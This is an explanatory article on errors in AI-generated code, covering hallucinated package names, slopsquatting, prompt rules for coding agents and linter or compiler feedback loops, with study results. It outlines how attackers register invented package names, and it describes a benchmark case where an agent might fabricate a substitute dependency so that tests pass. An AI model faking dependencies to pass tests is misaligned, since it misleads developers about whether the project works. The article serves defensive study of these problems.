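Packages are bundles of code that programmers share. Python programmers usually get them from an index called PyPI and JavaScript programmers from one called npm, and anyone can upload to either. The command `pip install requests` downloads the `requests` package from PyPI, and the line `import requests` makes it available in a program. If a package doesn't exist, the installation fails, and a program that tries to import it stops with a `ModuleNotFoundError`. Calling a function that doesn't exist in a real package also causes an error, but only when Python reaches the line with the call.

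### How models put a name together

In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered `react-codeshift`, an npm package name that had been circulating although no such package existed. The name apparently combines the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

A model can also extend a naming pattern. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gives an example from Claude Haiku 4.5, which imported `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger` just before the real package `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. Both names state the kind of data and then where or how to send it, but the first package does not exist. (Outsiders can't register this name, because the part before the slash belongs to an organisation.)

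Models also invent plausible-looking parameters for real functions and tools. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, found a call to `CountVectorizer`, a tool for counting words, with a parameter named `punctuation_pattern`. The tool's actual parameter is named `token_pattern`. Another program passed `suffixes` to the pandas function that creates a table, but pandas accepts that parameter only when merging tables.

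Some wrong names arise because a package is installed under one name and imported under another. Programs import `scikit-learn` as `sklearn`, for example. Churilov suggests that several models make the same mistake because they were trained on tutorials that refer to a package by its module name or an informal name.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, counted the single-character edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) needed to turn each of 76,489 invented Python package names into the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were one or two edits away, 37.9% were three to five away, and 48.6% were at least six away, so most were not simple misspellings. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* reports, citing Aikido, that 38% of the names merge two real packages. This seems to be the three-to-five-edit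 group described differently, but edit distance can't show whether a name is a merger.

Another 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages. Packages that had existed but were later deleted accounted for only 0.17%.

Familiar naming patterns are a more likely cause of nonexistent package names than tokenisation. Tokenisation makes new combinations possible, since a model writes a long name in several tokens rather than selecting from a list of complete packages, but models write many real names correctly in the same way. Spracklen and colleagues leave the tokeniser's role open. They also tested whether four models could tell if package names were valid, and three were right more than 75% of the time. Models therefore sometimes write a name that they would classify as invalid.

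### Rates in 2024 and 2026

Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models in Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow questions and half from descriptions of popular packages. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were not in the package indexes, including 205,474 different names. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, were missing from the indexes, compared with 21.7% for the open models.

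Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live indexes that November. The table shows the percentage of package mentions that were invented in both studies.

| Model | Study | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 3.59 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 5.76 | 8.65 |
| DeepSeek 33B | 2024 | 16.53 | 17.12 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2024 | 26.12 | 35.71 |
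| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 4.38 | 2.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 5.13 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2026 | 5.64 | 2.74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2026 | 5.51 | 2.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 5.95 | 2.67 |

For both languages combined, the newer models' rates ranged from 3.63% to 5.02%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model among them, had the second-highest rate at 4.80%. Churilov concludes that the newer models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024.

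The comparison is only approximate. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking each model which packages a program or task needed, while Churilov took the names from install commands and import lines. Churilov also excluded correct imports whose module name differs from the package name. An earlier version of Churilov's paper counted many of these as invented packages and reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Neither Claude model used extended thinking, and GPT-5.4-mini used minimal reasoning.

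Smaller models still have high rates of package hallucination. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Counting modules that come with Python as hallucinations would have raised the figure to 32.3%.

### How often the same name returns

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether invented package names were random slips by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each ten more times. The same name came back more than once for 58% of the prompts, including 43% for which it came back in all ten runs. It never came back for 39%.

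The repetition suggests that the invented name is often the model's most probable continuation. If so, reducing randomness should not eliminate the error. Restricting the models to more probable tokens did not lower the error rate in this study, and greedy decoding lowered it only from 24.7% to 19.3% in the later test of eight models.

However, the settings may explain part of the repetition. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01, which leaves almost no randomness. If they used the same setting for the repeats, a model would nearly always give the same answer to the same prompt.

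In Churilov's results, invented names recur across different prompts and models. All five models invented the same 104 names, which made up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. In the 2024 study, by contrast, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model.

### Registering an invented name

An invented package normally causes a harmless error, because there is nothing to install. But anyone can upload a package under an unused name, and a name that keeps returning gives an attacker time to prepare:

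1. The attacker asks popular models many ordinary programming questions and collects the package names that don't exist.
2. They upload malicious code under one of the names that come up often.
3. A programmer asks a similar question, receives the same name and installs the package.
4. The attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer, sometimes during the installation itself.

Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this slopsquatting in April 2025, according to Root.cz. Collecting the names is cheap. Churilov's whole experiment cost about $1,160 in model fees.

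A test showed that people install packages that models invent. Security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI as `huggingface-cli`, a name that models kept recommending instead of `huggingface_hub`. Aikido reports that the package had more than 30,000 authentic downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

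The name `react-codeshift` spread without anyone planting it. It appeared in a set of instructions for coding agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) reports that the name reached 237 GitHub repositories through copies of these instructions. Eriksen registered the name to keep attackers out. npm then recorded downloads of the package, and DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* describes attempts by agents to install it.

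Koi Security analysed the PhantomRaven malware campaign in October 2025 and linked package names in it to slopsquatting. DZone describes a malicious npm package called `unused-imports`, which people can confuse with the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. A person could leave out the prefix without a model's help, so the name alone does not prove that the attacker got it from a model.

Churilov found that people had registered packages under 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months, and that at least one of the packages contained malware. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so the other registrations were not necessarily attacks.

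Churilov's list of names shared by all five models had become public by mistake, which gave the study a comparison group. A package appeared under one of the 104 names on the list (1.0%) and under 24 of the other 2,178 (1.1%). Publication therefore had no visible effect, but the main test could reliably detect only a rise to about 10%.

Package names once used for malware are a further risk. The models suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malicious packages, which the indexes had since removed.

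### Looking up a package before installing it

A coding agent that can search PyPI or npm can find out that a name is unused and choose another package. This should prevent many of the errors in these studies, but Churilov did not test agents with search, so the 2026 rates do not show how often such agents still make these errors or install the wrong package.

Software around the model can enforce the lookup. *YUL* (2026) describes a check that blocks an agent from adding an invented package to a project's list of dependencies. The check runs before the agent saves the file and does not depend on the model detecting the error.

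But a lookup only shows whether someone has registered the name. In *Package Hallucinations* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues point out that a malicious package passes this check as soon as the attacker uploads it. Attackers can also add convincing documentation.

A model can suggest a package that exists and is harmless but is the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a paper had given as examples of model inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which models suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The package for that task is `tabula-py`, while `tabula` formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012.

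Supplying real package names in the prompt also helps only partly. In the test of eight models, it cut the average package hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues got a larger reduction, from 16.14% to 2.66%, by fine-tuning DeepSeek 6.7B on answers with valid packages. But the share of HumanEval problems the model solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

An agent may also know that a package exists but be unable to obtain it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tests this with projects that need, for example, a package from a private server for which the agent has no password. An agent could write a substitute under the missing package's name so that the project's tests pass, but the tests would then no longer show that the project works with the real package.

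### Finding invented functions without running the code

Checking a function or parameter requires information about the library's contents as well as its name. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested how well static analysis, which examines code without running it, can do this. They compared four methods:

- Mypy checks whether values have the types that a program or library declares.
- Pyright also works out types that nobody has declared.
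- A grammar, built automatically from the libraries' documentation, lists the permitted functions and parameters.
- As a baseline, OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether the code would run.

Six models wrote Python programs for three benchmarks that require libraries. The researchers ran the programs and counted four types of exception as signs of an invented feature: TypeError, AttributeError, ImportError and ModuleNotFoundError. The table shows the percentage of these cases in GPT-4's programs that each method flagged.

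| Method | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mypy | 26 | 70 | 8 |
| Pyright | 84 | 71 | 24 |
| Grammar | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 26 | 8 | 14 |

Across all six models, Pyright flagged between 14% and 85% of cases. A flag does not always mean that Pyright found the actual error, so the researchers inspected 200 cases per benchmark by hand. They also judged whether a better static tool could have caught each one.

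| Mypy and Pyright combined | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged the program | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Flagged it for the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Could catch the error at best | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

Much of the gap between the last two rows comes from types that change as a program runs. In pandas, averaging one column of a table can give a different type of object than averaging two. A function that exists for one type may not exist for the other, so the tool has to follow each value through the program. Current tools often lose track of values inside small functions that the program passes to other functions.

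Library descriptions are also incomplete. NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list, but the description available to the tools doesn't include this requirement, so the tools accept a list of pairs. The grammar missed the invented `punctuation_pattern` because it only recognises calls that begin with the library's name, and the program had imported `CountVectorizer` directly.

Even a perfect static tool could not catch some other errors. Some depend on the data, such as a column that mixes numbers and text. Others come from the benchmark. A task may ask for a "dataset" without specifying the format, and the program then fails because the test supplies a format the model did not expect. Unclear requirements for input or output explained about a third of the inspected cases in Odex and BigCodeBench.

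The four exceptions also cover cases where the model invented nothing. One of the paper's examples is an import of `numpy_indexed`, a real package that was missing from the test environment. Another is `tf.Session`, where the model reproduced outdated code: the name existed in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, but is no longer available in the second. Pyright can detect both outdated and invented calls if it has the right information about the installed version, but an outdated call needs to be replaced with its modern equivalent, while an invented function may not have one.

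## Rules written into the prompt

When a model keeps importing a package that does not exist, the simplest response is to add a rule to the prompt telling it not to. A rule needs no extra software or training, and a developer can add one as soon as an error appears. In *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and Zhu (2025) collected such rules in a file and reported which ones worked and which failed.

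Their system writes programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat change over space and time. It extends XLB, a Python library for simulating fluids. A user describes the equation and the algorithm in a text file. Several agents, each a language model with its own role, then produce the code:

1. The Generator writes a new module and a test program, with all of XLB's code in its system prompt.
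2. An Inspector compares the mathematics with the user's description and sends errors back.
3. An ordinary program runs the test.
4. If Python reports an error, the Debugger rewrites the module and a second Inspector checks it.

The rules are in a file of guidelines against errors the researchers had already seen. The file is part of the Debugger's system prompt, so it mainly affects repairs rather than the first draft.

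### Six rules for the Debugger

Wu and colleagues gave three models four tasks and ran each combination ten times. The first task was to write a new solver for a substance that drifts with a current and spreads out, such as dye in a river. The second was to add two kinds of boundary condition, which fix what happens at the edges of the simulated area. The third was to add a chemical reaction to the solver, and the fourth was to adapt XLB's existing flow solver to fluids like paint, whose thickness depends on how they move. The table shows how many of the ten attempts succeeded.

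| Model | Drift and spread | Boundary conditions | Added reaction | Paint-like fluids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 8 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| o3-mini | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. A system that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about 6% of such tests, so o3-mini's three successes with boundary conditions may not mean that it was better at them.

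Most of the failures were programs that ran but gave wrong results. In one, the Debugger left out the step that moves the substance along with the current, and wrote in a comment that this equation did not need it. In others, the agents put boundary conditions on the wrong edges. The guidelines covered simpler errors, most of which stop the program. The paper quotes six of the rules.

| Error | Rule | Result |
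|---|---|---|
| Array operations with sizes that do not match | "Do not use the function einsum()" | Worked |
| Importing `jmp`, a library that is not installed | "Do not import library jmp" | Worked |
| Saving results as .csv or .png files | "You must produce the .vtk, .vtu files for evaluation" | Worked |
| Using `omega` before defining it | "The variable omega must be provided" | Failed |
| Giving `omega` the wrong type of value | "The constant omega must be a float" | Failed |
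| Importing `PeriodicBC`, which XLB does not define | "You cannot import PeriodicBC from src/boundary_conditions.py" | Failed |

The paper does not give error counts with and without each rule, so the last column relies on the researchers' own judgement.

The rules about `jmp` and `PeriodicBC` have almost the same form, and Wu and colleagues attribute both errors to code in the models' training data. Yet only the `jmp` rule worked, probably because the program does not need `jmp` and a model can leave it out. `einsum`, which multiplies and sums arrays, is also easy to replace with other functions.

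`PeriodicBC` is a common name in other solvers for periodic boundaries, where whatever leaves on one side comes back in on the other. Two of the test programs needed such boundaries. XLB applies them by default, so the correct program needs no code for them, but the rule leaves this out. A model that follows the rule still needs periodic boundaries and has no approved way to set them. A rule such as "Boundaries are periodic by default, so do not set them" might have worked better.

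The researchers instead added an empty class called `PeriodicBC` to XLB so that the import succeeds. Charlie Eriksen similarly registered the invented package name `react-codeshift`. In both cases the model can keep making the mistake, but the mistake does less harm.

### Why a new name for omega worked

In XLB, `omega` is a number that controls how quickly the simulated fluid returns to equilibrium. A simplified version of the first error looks like this:

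```python
sim = Solver(omega=omega)    # NameError
omega = 1.0
```

Wu and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is that `omega` appears so often in XLB that the models mistake it for a global variable, although it is local. A model that makes this mistake has no reason to define `omega`, and the rule does not correct the mistake because "must be provided" does not specify where to define it.

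The other possible cause is training on public code that has no separate variable called `omega`. A program can pass the value directly to a function or write out its formula where it is needed. A model trained mostly on such programs may leave out the line that defines the variable.

The researchers then renamed `omega` to `freq_val`, and both errors disappeared. If they made the change throughout XLB, `freq_val` appeared there as often as `omega` had, so frequent use in the library could not explain the errors by itself. That would favour the second cause. But the new name may also have helped because "val" suggests a value that someone has to supply.

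Tokenisation is an unlikely explanation, because `omega` is a common word and `freq_val` probably takes at least as many tokens. The result is more like those of the experiments with changed operators, in which most models applied new rules much better to unfamiliar symbols than to a `+` redefined as subtraction. What a model has learned about a name can interfere with a written rule, and using a new name removes much of that interference.

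Renaming is practical only for people who control the code. Changing a name in a public library can break every program that uses it, and no one can rename Python's `list` to stop models from overwriting it.

### Counting instructions in Claude's system prompts

Anthropic has included a rule against miscounting letters in the system prompts it publishes for its Claude apps. *System-Prompts für Claude Sonnet 3.5*, the German edition of one of the pages with these prompts, shows when the rule appeared. The versions of 12 July and 9 September 2024 do not mention counting. In the next version, Anthropic states that Claude can count accurately only "if it writes a number tag after each requested item" and instructs it to do this for small numbers of words, letters or characters. For long texts, Claude should explain that it can only estimate unless it copies out every item. The version of 22 November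 2024 has the same instruction.

For the r's in "strawberry", an answer that follows the rule might contain this line:

```text
s  t  r(1)  a  w  b  e  r(2)  r(3)  y
```

The model writes the letters separately and keeps the count in the text, so it does not have to do either internally. Both parts seem to matter. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a running count helped GPT-4o mini greatly when each letter had its own token, but made it less accurate on plain strings of more than 20 letters. An instruction to count step by step could therefore do harm if the model doesn't also separate the letters. (In that experiment the letters were already separate in the prompt, whereas Claude has to spell the word itself.)

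By May 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the current model, the instruction was stricter. The blog post *Claude's System Prompt: Chatbots Are More Than Just Models* (2025) quotes the new version, which tells Claude to count by "assigning a number to each" item and to answer only after counting. The order matters because a model tends to stick to a number it has already given, as ChatGPT's voice mode did with "seventeen".

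Anthropic dropped the instruction from the prompts for Claude 4. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025), a second post on the same blog, reports that Claude 4 answered the strawberry question correctly without it, and concludes that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the model to count step by step. This is plausible, but the correct answer is weak evidence for it, because the strawberry question is the best known of its kind and the model may have memorised the answer.

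In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that someone once did the thing they warn against. By the same logic, Anthropic may have removed the line because the error had become rare. But for current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, so other chats could have different instructions.

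The prompts come without error rates, so they don't show how well the rule worked. Anthropic doesn't add these prompts to API requests, so a developer could measure the rule's effect by asking a model the same letter questions with and without it.

### Telling a model to write clean code

In the master's thesis *Code Quality of Open-Source LLM* (Saarland University), Dong (2025) measured the effect of much more general instructions. Three open models each wrote Python code for 378 tasks from two benchmarks, using five different prompts. Dong ran Pylint and the security checker Bandit on the resulting 5,670 programs and on 378 solutions written by people. Dong counts most of the tools' warnings as code smells, or signs of possible problems.

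The plain prompt only asked for code. The others added the following:

- The quality prompt asked for clean code that "avoids code smells".
- The persona prompt told the model to act as an expert in software quality.
- The step-by-step prompt repeated the quality instruction and added "Let's think step by step".
- The self-review prompt had the model write a program, look for code smells in it, and then improve it.

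The table gives the average number of code smells per program, taken from the thesis's charts. (Some figures in its text differ slightly.)

| Benchmark and model | Plain | Quality | Persona | Step by step | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval, Phi-3-mini | 1.70 | 1.41 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| CoderEval, Phi-4 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.50 |
| CoderEval, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1.74 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.09 | 1.60 |
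| BigCodeBench-Hard, Phi-3-mini | 2.27 | 2.37 | 2.62 | 2.26 | 2.90 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Phi-4 | 1.82 | 1.88 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.39 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1.88 | 1.84 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 2.61 |

The quality prompt helped on CoderEval, which consists of functions from real projects, but made almost no difference on the harder benchmark. The only statistically significant improvement was Qwen's on CoderEval. About half of that improvement came from eliminating all 87 warnings about bad indentation.

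Warnings about undefined variables fell only from 89 to 65. Dong takes this as a sign that prompts can make code tidier more easily than they can prevent invented names. But many of these warnings may be false alarms, because Pylint checked each CoderEval function without the project it belongs to. It also reported nearly 400 undefined variables in the human solutions.

Self-review produced more code smells than the plain prompt in five of the six comparisons. In one program, the model replaced the text `'v1'` with a tidier-looking constant, `SPEC_VERSION_V1`, that the program never defines. With Phi-3-mini on BigCodeBench-Hard, warnings about redefined outer names rose from 18 to 46. Some of the longer programs also handled failed web requests better, though.

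The rules for XLB named specific errors, but none of Dong's prompts did. A model told to avoid code smells has to infer what counts as one. Dong's results are therefore evidence about general advice, and a rule against one particular mistake might work better.

### Project files for coding agents

Many software projects now keep their rules in a file called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which a coding agent reads when it starts work. The file can explain how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which mistakes to avoid.

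Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested several agents on two benchmarks of programming tasks and found that AGENTS.md files did not significantly improve performance. The agents' records show that they still followed the instructions in these files well, and tested and explored the code more thoroughly as a result.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, asked whether it matters how an agent receives the information. The study removed `AGENTS.md` from each project and gave two agents information in other ways. One method put the whole file into the prompt. Another gave the agent a hint about where to find pages to look up when needed. For all but one project, those pages came from a broader, automatically generated wiki, so a difference between the two methods could be due to the content as well as the delivery.

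*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, lists both studies as null or conflicting results. Khatri also describes an earlier study in which the files saved agents time and tokens, so a file can be useful even if the agent solves no more tasks.

These results provide little evidence about whether a rule against a single rare error works. In the HumanEval tests by Wen and colleagues, overwritten built-in functions stopped fewer than 1% of attempts, so a rule that prevented every such error would have raised the success rate by less than one percentage point. If an agent solves half the tasks in a benchmark of 300, its score has a standard error of about three points, so an improvement of one point would be very hard to detect. Researchers have to count the error itself to find out whether such a rule works.

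### The cost of adding more rules

A team that adds a rule after every mistake will end up with a long file. Even if a model follows each rule reliably, it may often break at least one. If it follows each of n rules with probability p, and its lapses are independent, the probability that it follows all of them is:

P(all followed) = pⁿ

With p = 0.98 (an invented figure), the chance of following every rule is 82% for 10 rules and 36% for 50. The calculation is too pessimistic in counting every rule, because most don't apply to a given task. A program that doesn't use arrays can't break a rule about `einsum`. A fall in p as the file grows would have the opposite effect, making the calculation too optimistic. This could happen if two rules conflict or a relevant rule is hard to find among many others.

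Comparing agents with and without a project file cannot separate these effects. A better test would use the same rule and the same tasks that tend to trigger the error throughout, gradually add unrelated rules, and count how often the error returns.

Looking up rules only when they are needed keeps the prompt short, but the model may miss the rule that matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a model follows a rule 90% of the time when the prompt contains 50 rules and 98% of the time when it contains five. Looking up five rules is then better only if the lookup finds the right one more than about 92% of the time, since 0.92 × 0.98 is about 0.90.

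Long files also go out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that teams measure the effect of these files and maintain them like any other configuration. Its author keeps one as a record of past failures, much like the guidelines for XLB. The author also found a README that gave three different counts of the same collection. An outdated rule can itself cause errors, for example by banning a function that a later version of the library has fixed.

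### Bans compared with procedures

A rule can name a result the model should avoid, such as a call to `einsum`, or it can prescribe a procedure, such as numbering each letter before answering. There is evidence that procedures work better for counting, perhaps because they tell the model what to do, but not that they work better in general.

A ban on wrong counts would be useless, because a model that could recognise a wrong count would have little need for the rule. Numbering the letters changes how the model arrives at its answer. A model can, however, follow a ban on `jmp` without extra work, because it can recognise the forbidden name as it writes. Anthropic's September 2024 prompt similarly told Claude not to begin a reply with "Certainly".

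The XLB rules cannot show whether giving the model a procedure helps, because all six name a result that is either forbidden or required. Two of the three bans worked, as did one of the three requirements. Dong's experiment included procedures, but they did not help. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the quality instruction increased the number of code smells in four of the six comparisons, and self-review usually did worse than no instruction. But these procedures do not tell the model which names to look up or what to compare them with, whereas the counting rule specifies each step.

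Tests on misleading code by Lam and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of rule can work together. An instruction to ignore comments helped DeepSeek-V3 much more when the model also wrote out its steps. But telling a model to check something is not always enough. In Guzmán Lorenzo's case study, Claude Opus 4.6 kept a false name even when the prompt included an instruction to check the names.

The usual rule against overwriting built-ins is "Do not name a variable after a Python built-in function". To follow it, a model has to identify `max` as a built-in just when `max =` seems the natural thing to write. A more specific rule could supply the replacement, for example "Store the result of `max` in `max_value` and the result of `sum` in `total`". Unlike the rule about `PeriodicBC`, it would give the model another familiar name to write. But it would cover only the names it lists, and Python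 has dozens of other built-in functions.

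## Checking the output

A rule against reusing built-in names works only if the model applies it while writing, but a check of the finished answer can catch the error even when the model did not apply the rule. Checks differ in the information they use. A model that rereads its answer has only the text and what it learned in training. A linter adds a fixed set of rules, a compiler adds the programming language's requirements, and a test run adds the program's behaviour.

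### Five checks on one program

The line `max = max(values)` always fails inside a function, but it works the first time at the top level of a file.

| Check | Inside a function | At the top level, with no later call to `max` |
|---|---|---|
| The model rereads its code | May notice the clash | May notice the clash |
| Pylint (linter) | Warning W0622 | Warning W0622 |
| Type checker | Can report that `max` has no value yet | Depends on the tool |
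| Python's compiler | Accepts the code | Accepts the code |
| Test run | UnboundLocalError | Passes |

A program can complete a single run without failing even if a linter flags an error in it. Importing a file does not run the bodies of its functions, so a test run catches an error inside a function only if a test calls that function.

Python compiles a file before running it, but this step mainly checks syntax, and the line's syntax is valid. A C++ compiler is stricter and rejects `int max = max(a, b);` because the new variable hides the function as soon as the program declares it.

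The linter misses errors too. Renaming the variable to `largest` removes the W0622 warning, but the function still divides by zero when every value in the list is 0. A test with such a list would find that error.

For questions about spelling, a short program can count the letters in place of the model. This check does not help with generated code.

### Linter results as feedback

A linter only reports problems, so someone still has to fix them. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, gave this job to GPT-4o. They used PythonSecurityEval, a benchmark of 470 short programming tasks with security risks, and repeated the following steps up to ten times for each program:

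1. Pylint and the security checker Bandit list the issues in the program.
2. The software selects one, two, three, five or all of them, favouring the most serious.
3. It inserts a description of each selected issue at the relevant place in the code and asks GPT-4o for a corrected program.
4. It keeps the new version if its score is at least as good as the old one's.

A security issue lowers a program's score by 10 to 30 points, and any other issue lowers it by 3. A program that passes all its tests always scores higher than one that doesn't. The table shows the percentage of programs with each type of issue and the percentage that passed their tests in two of the five experiments.

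| Programs with | One issue per round: before | One issue: after | All issues per round: before | All issues: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security issues | 44 | 15 | 45 | 14 |
| Style issues, such as missing documentation | 86 | 33 | 84 | 12 |
| Pylint warnings | 59 | 22 | 55 | 11 |
| Pylint errors | 21 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| All tests passed | 37 | 47 | 38 | 48 |

Linter warnings, which include redefined built-ins, became much rarer. Errors, which include failed imports and undefined names, fell by only five or six points. Later prompts also described any failed tests, so the improvement in test results does not come from the linter alone.

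Ten types of issue made up 93% of the remaining issues. The most common was names that broke Python's naming conventions, with 1,892 cases, followed by imports that Pylint could not resolve, with 746. Some of those imports may be correct, since Pylint reports the same error when a real package isn't installed on the computer running the check.

Redefined outer names (W0621) were also among the ten, and GPT-4o introduced 140 new ones during the repairs. The paper seems to list this warning as fully resolved, but the code beside it, W0612, is Pylint's code for an unused variable. Redefined built-ins were not among the ten, and the paper gives no separate count for them.

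GPT-4o also introduced 189 syntax errors, and the scoring may have helped keep some of them in the code. Pylint cannot analyse a file with a syntax error, so it reports that error and little else. If two versions both fail their tests, one with five ordinary warnings loses 15 points, while one with a syntax error may lose only 3. The software would then keep the version with the syntax error. Rejecting any program that does not compile would be a simple remedy.

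In Dong's experiment with smaller open models, asking a model to review its own code usually increased the number of code smells. Blyth and colleagues' loop gave GPT-4o the location of each problem and discarded versions with worse scores, and both probably helped. But the researchers counted the same Pylint warnings that the loop was designed to reduce, so the results partly show that GPT-4o can remove Pylint warnings.

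### Self-critique with error messages

Earlier work had combined a model's own critique with messages from running the code. In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) took 120 programs by GPT-4 that had failed their tests and gave each one back to GPT-4 with the task, a list of bug types and the result of running the program. GPT-4 had to explain the cause, locate the bug and write a new version.

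GPT-4 repaired 29 of the 120 failed programs in the first round and 6 of the remaining 91 in the second, or 29.2% in total. This is the share of failed programs repaired, although the paper's abstract describes it as an increase in the passing rate. GPT-4 had solved 63.8% of the original problems on average. If the 120 programs were typical of its failures, repairing the same share of all its failures would raise that figure by about 11 percentage points.

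GPT-4 removed all the syntax errors in the first round. Of the programs that had crashed, 23% then passed their tests, and another 46% ran without crashing but gave wrong answers. So when GPT-4 got an error message, it often removed the error without making the program correct.

It is also unclear how much the critique itself contributed, because the experiment had no version with the error message but without the critique. In a separate test with 100 faulty programs, GPT-4 chose the right bug type from the most detailed list in 5.2% of cases, while experts working without GPT-4 were right in 91.7%. In the critique experiment, GPT-4 also didn't have to decide whether a program needed fixing, because the researchers included only programs that had failed.

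### Compiler errors and feedback

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected a much larger set of 86,726 programs that either failed to compile or crashed when run. Seven models wrote them in C, C++, Java and Rust as answers to 1,651 programming-contest problems. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors into types, and its labels exactly matched those of human experts for 81% to 91% of a sample, depending on language and kind of error. The table shows the most common compilation errors as percentages of all compilation errors in each language.

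| Compilation error | C++ | C | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 56.6 | 35.5 | 8.1 | 20.5 |
| Incompatible types | 20.3 | 21.9 | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| Undeclared variable | 6.1 | 10.4 | 15.7 | 3.8 |
| Undeclared function | 6.8 | 16.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Missing imports are less common in Java and Rust partly because those languages make many basic features available automatically. In the study, names defined more than once made up no more than 3% of compilation errors in any language. The most common cause of crashes in C, C++ and Java was reading or writing outside the bounds of a list or other structure. In Rust it was numeric overflow, where a result is too large for the number type that stores it. Rust stopped the program when this happened, while the other languages usually continue with a wrong number.

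Most of the models are small or date from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test the newest leading models. The newest model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, made only one missing-import error in C++, compared with 532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But newer models do not always avoid such errors better than older ones. Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) report in *ReCatcher* that GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on missing imports and declarations in Python.

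For six of the models, the dataset also includes up to two more attempts made after feedback from testing. The next table shows what happened to each type of compilation error.

| Error | Still there | Gone, but tests fail | Program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Undeclared function | 13.7% | 78.4% | 7.9% |
| Incompatible types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |

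With feedback, the models fixed missing imports in about 80% of cases, which Nogueira and colleagues describe as reliable, but only one program in eight then passed its tests. The researchers attribute the lower success rate for undeclared variables to the need to understand how the rest of the program uses the variable.

Problem difficulty may also contribute. Undeclared variables made up 4.4% of compilation errors on the easiest problems and 9.1% on the second-hardest group, while the share of missing imports fell as problems became harder. Programs with undeclared variables were therefore more likely than those with missing imports to be attempts at hard problems, which a model may fail even after fixing the variable.

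Feedback helped less with crashes. About 60% to 75% of the programs that had crashed still failed to compile or crashed afterwards, and fewer than 10% passed their tests. Part of the difference arises because the researchers defined a fix more strictly for crashes. They counted a crash as unfixed if the new program failed with any error, but a compilation error as unfixed only if the same error remained.

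In a separate experiment, the models had to reason step by step before writing code. In C++, compilation errors fell from 6,706 to 5,909. Missing imports fell from 3,795 to about 2,400, but calls to undeclared functions rose from 454 to about 740. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning leads to more elaborate programs, which have more parts that a model can leave undefined. In Java, the number of crashes barely changed.

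### Rereading without outside information

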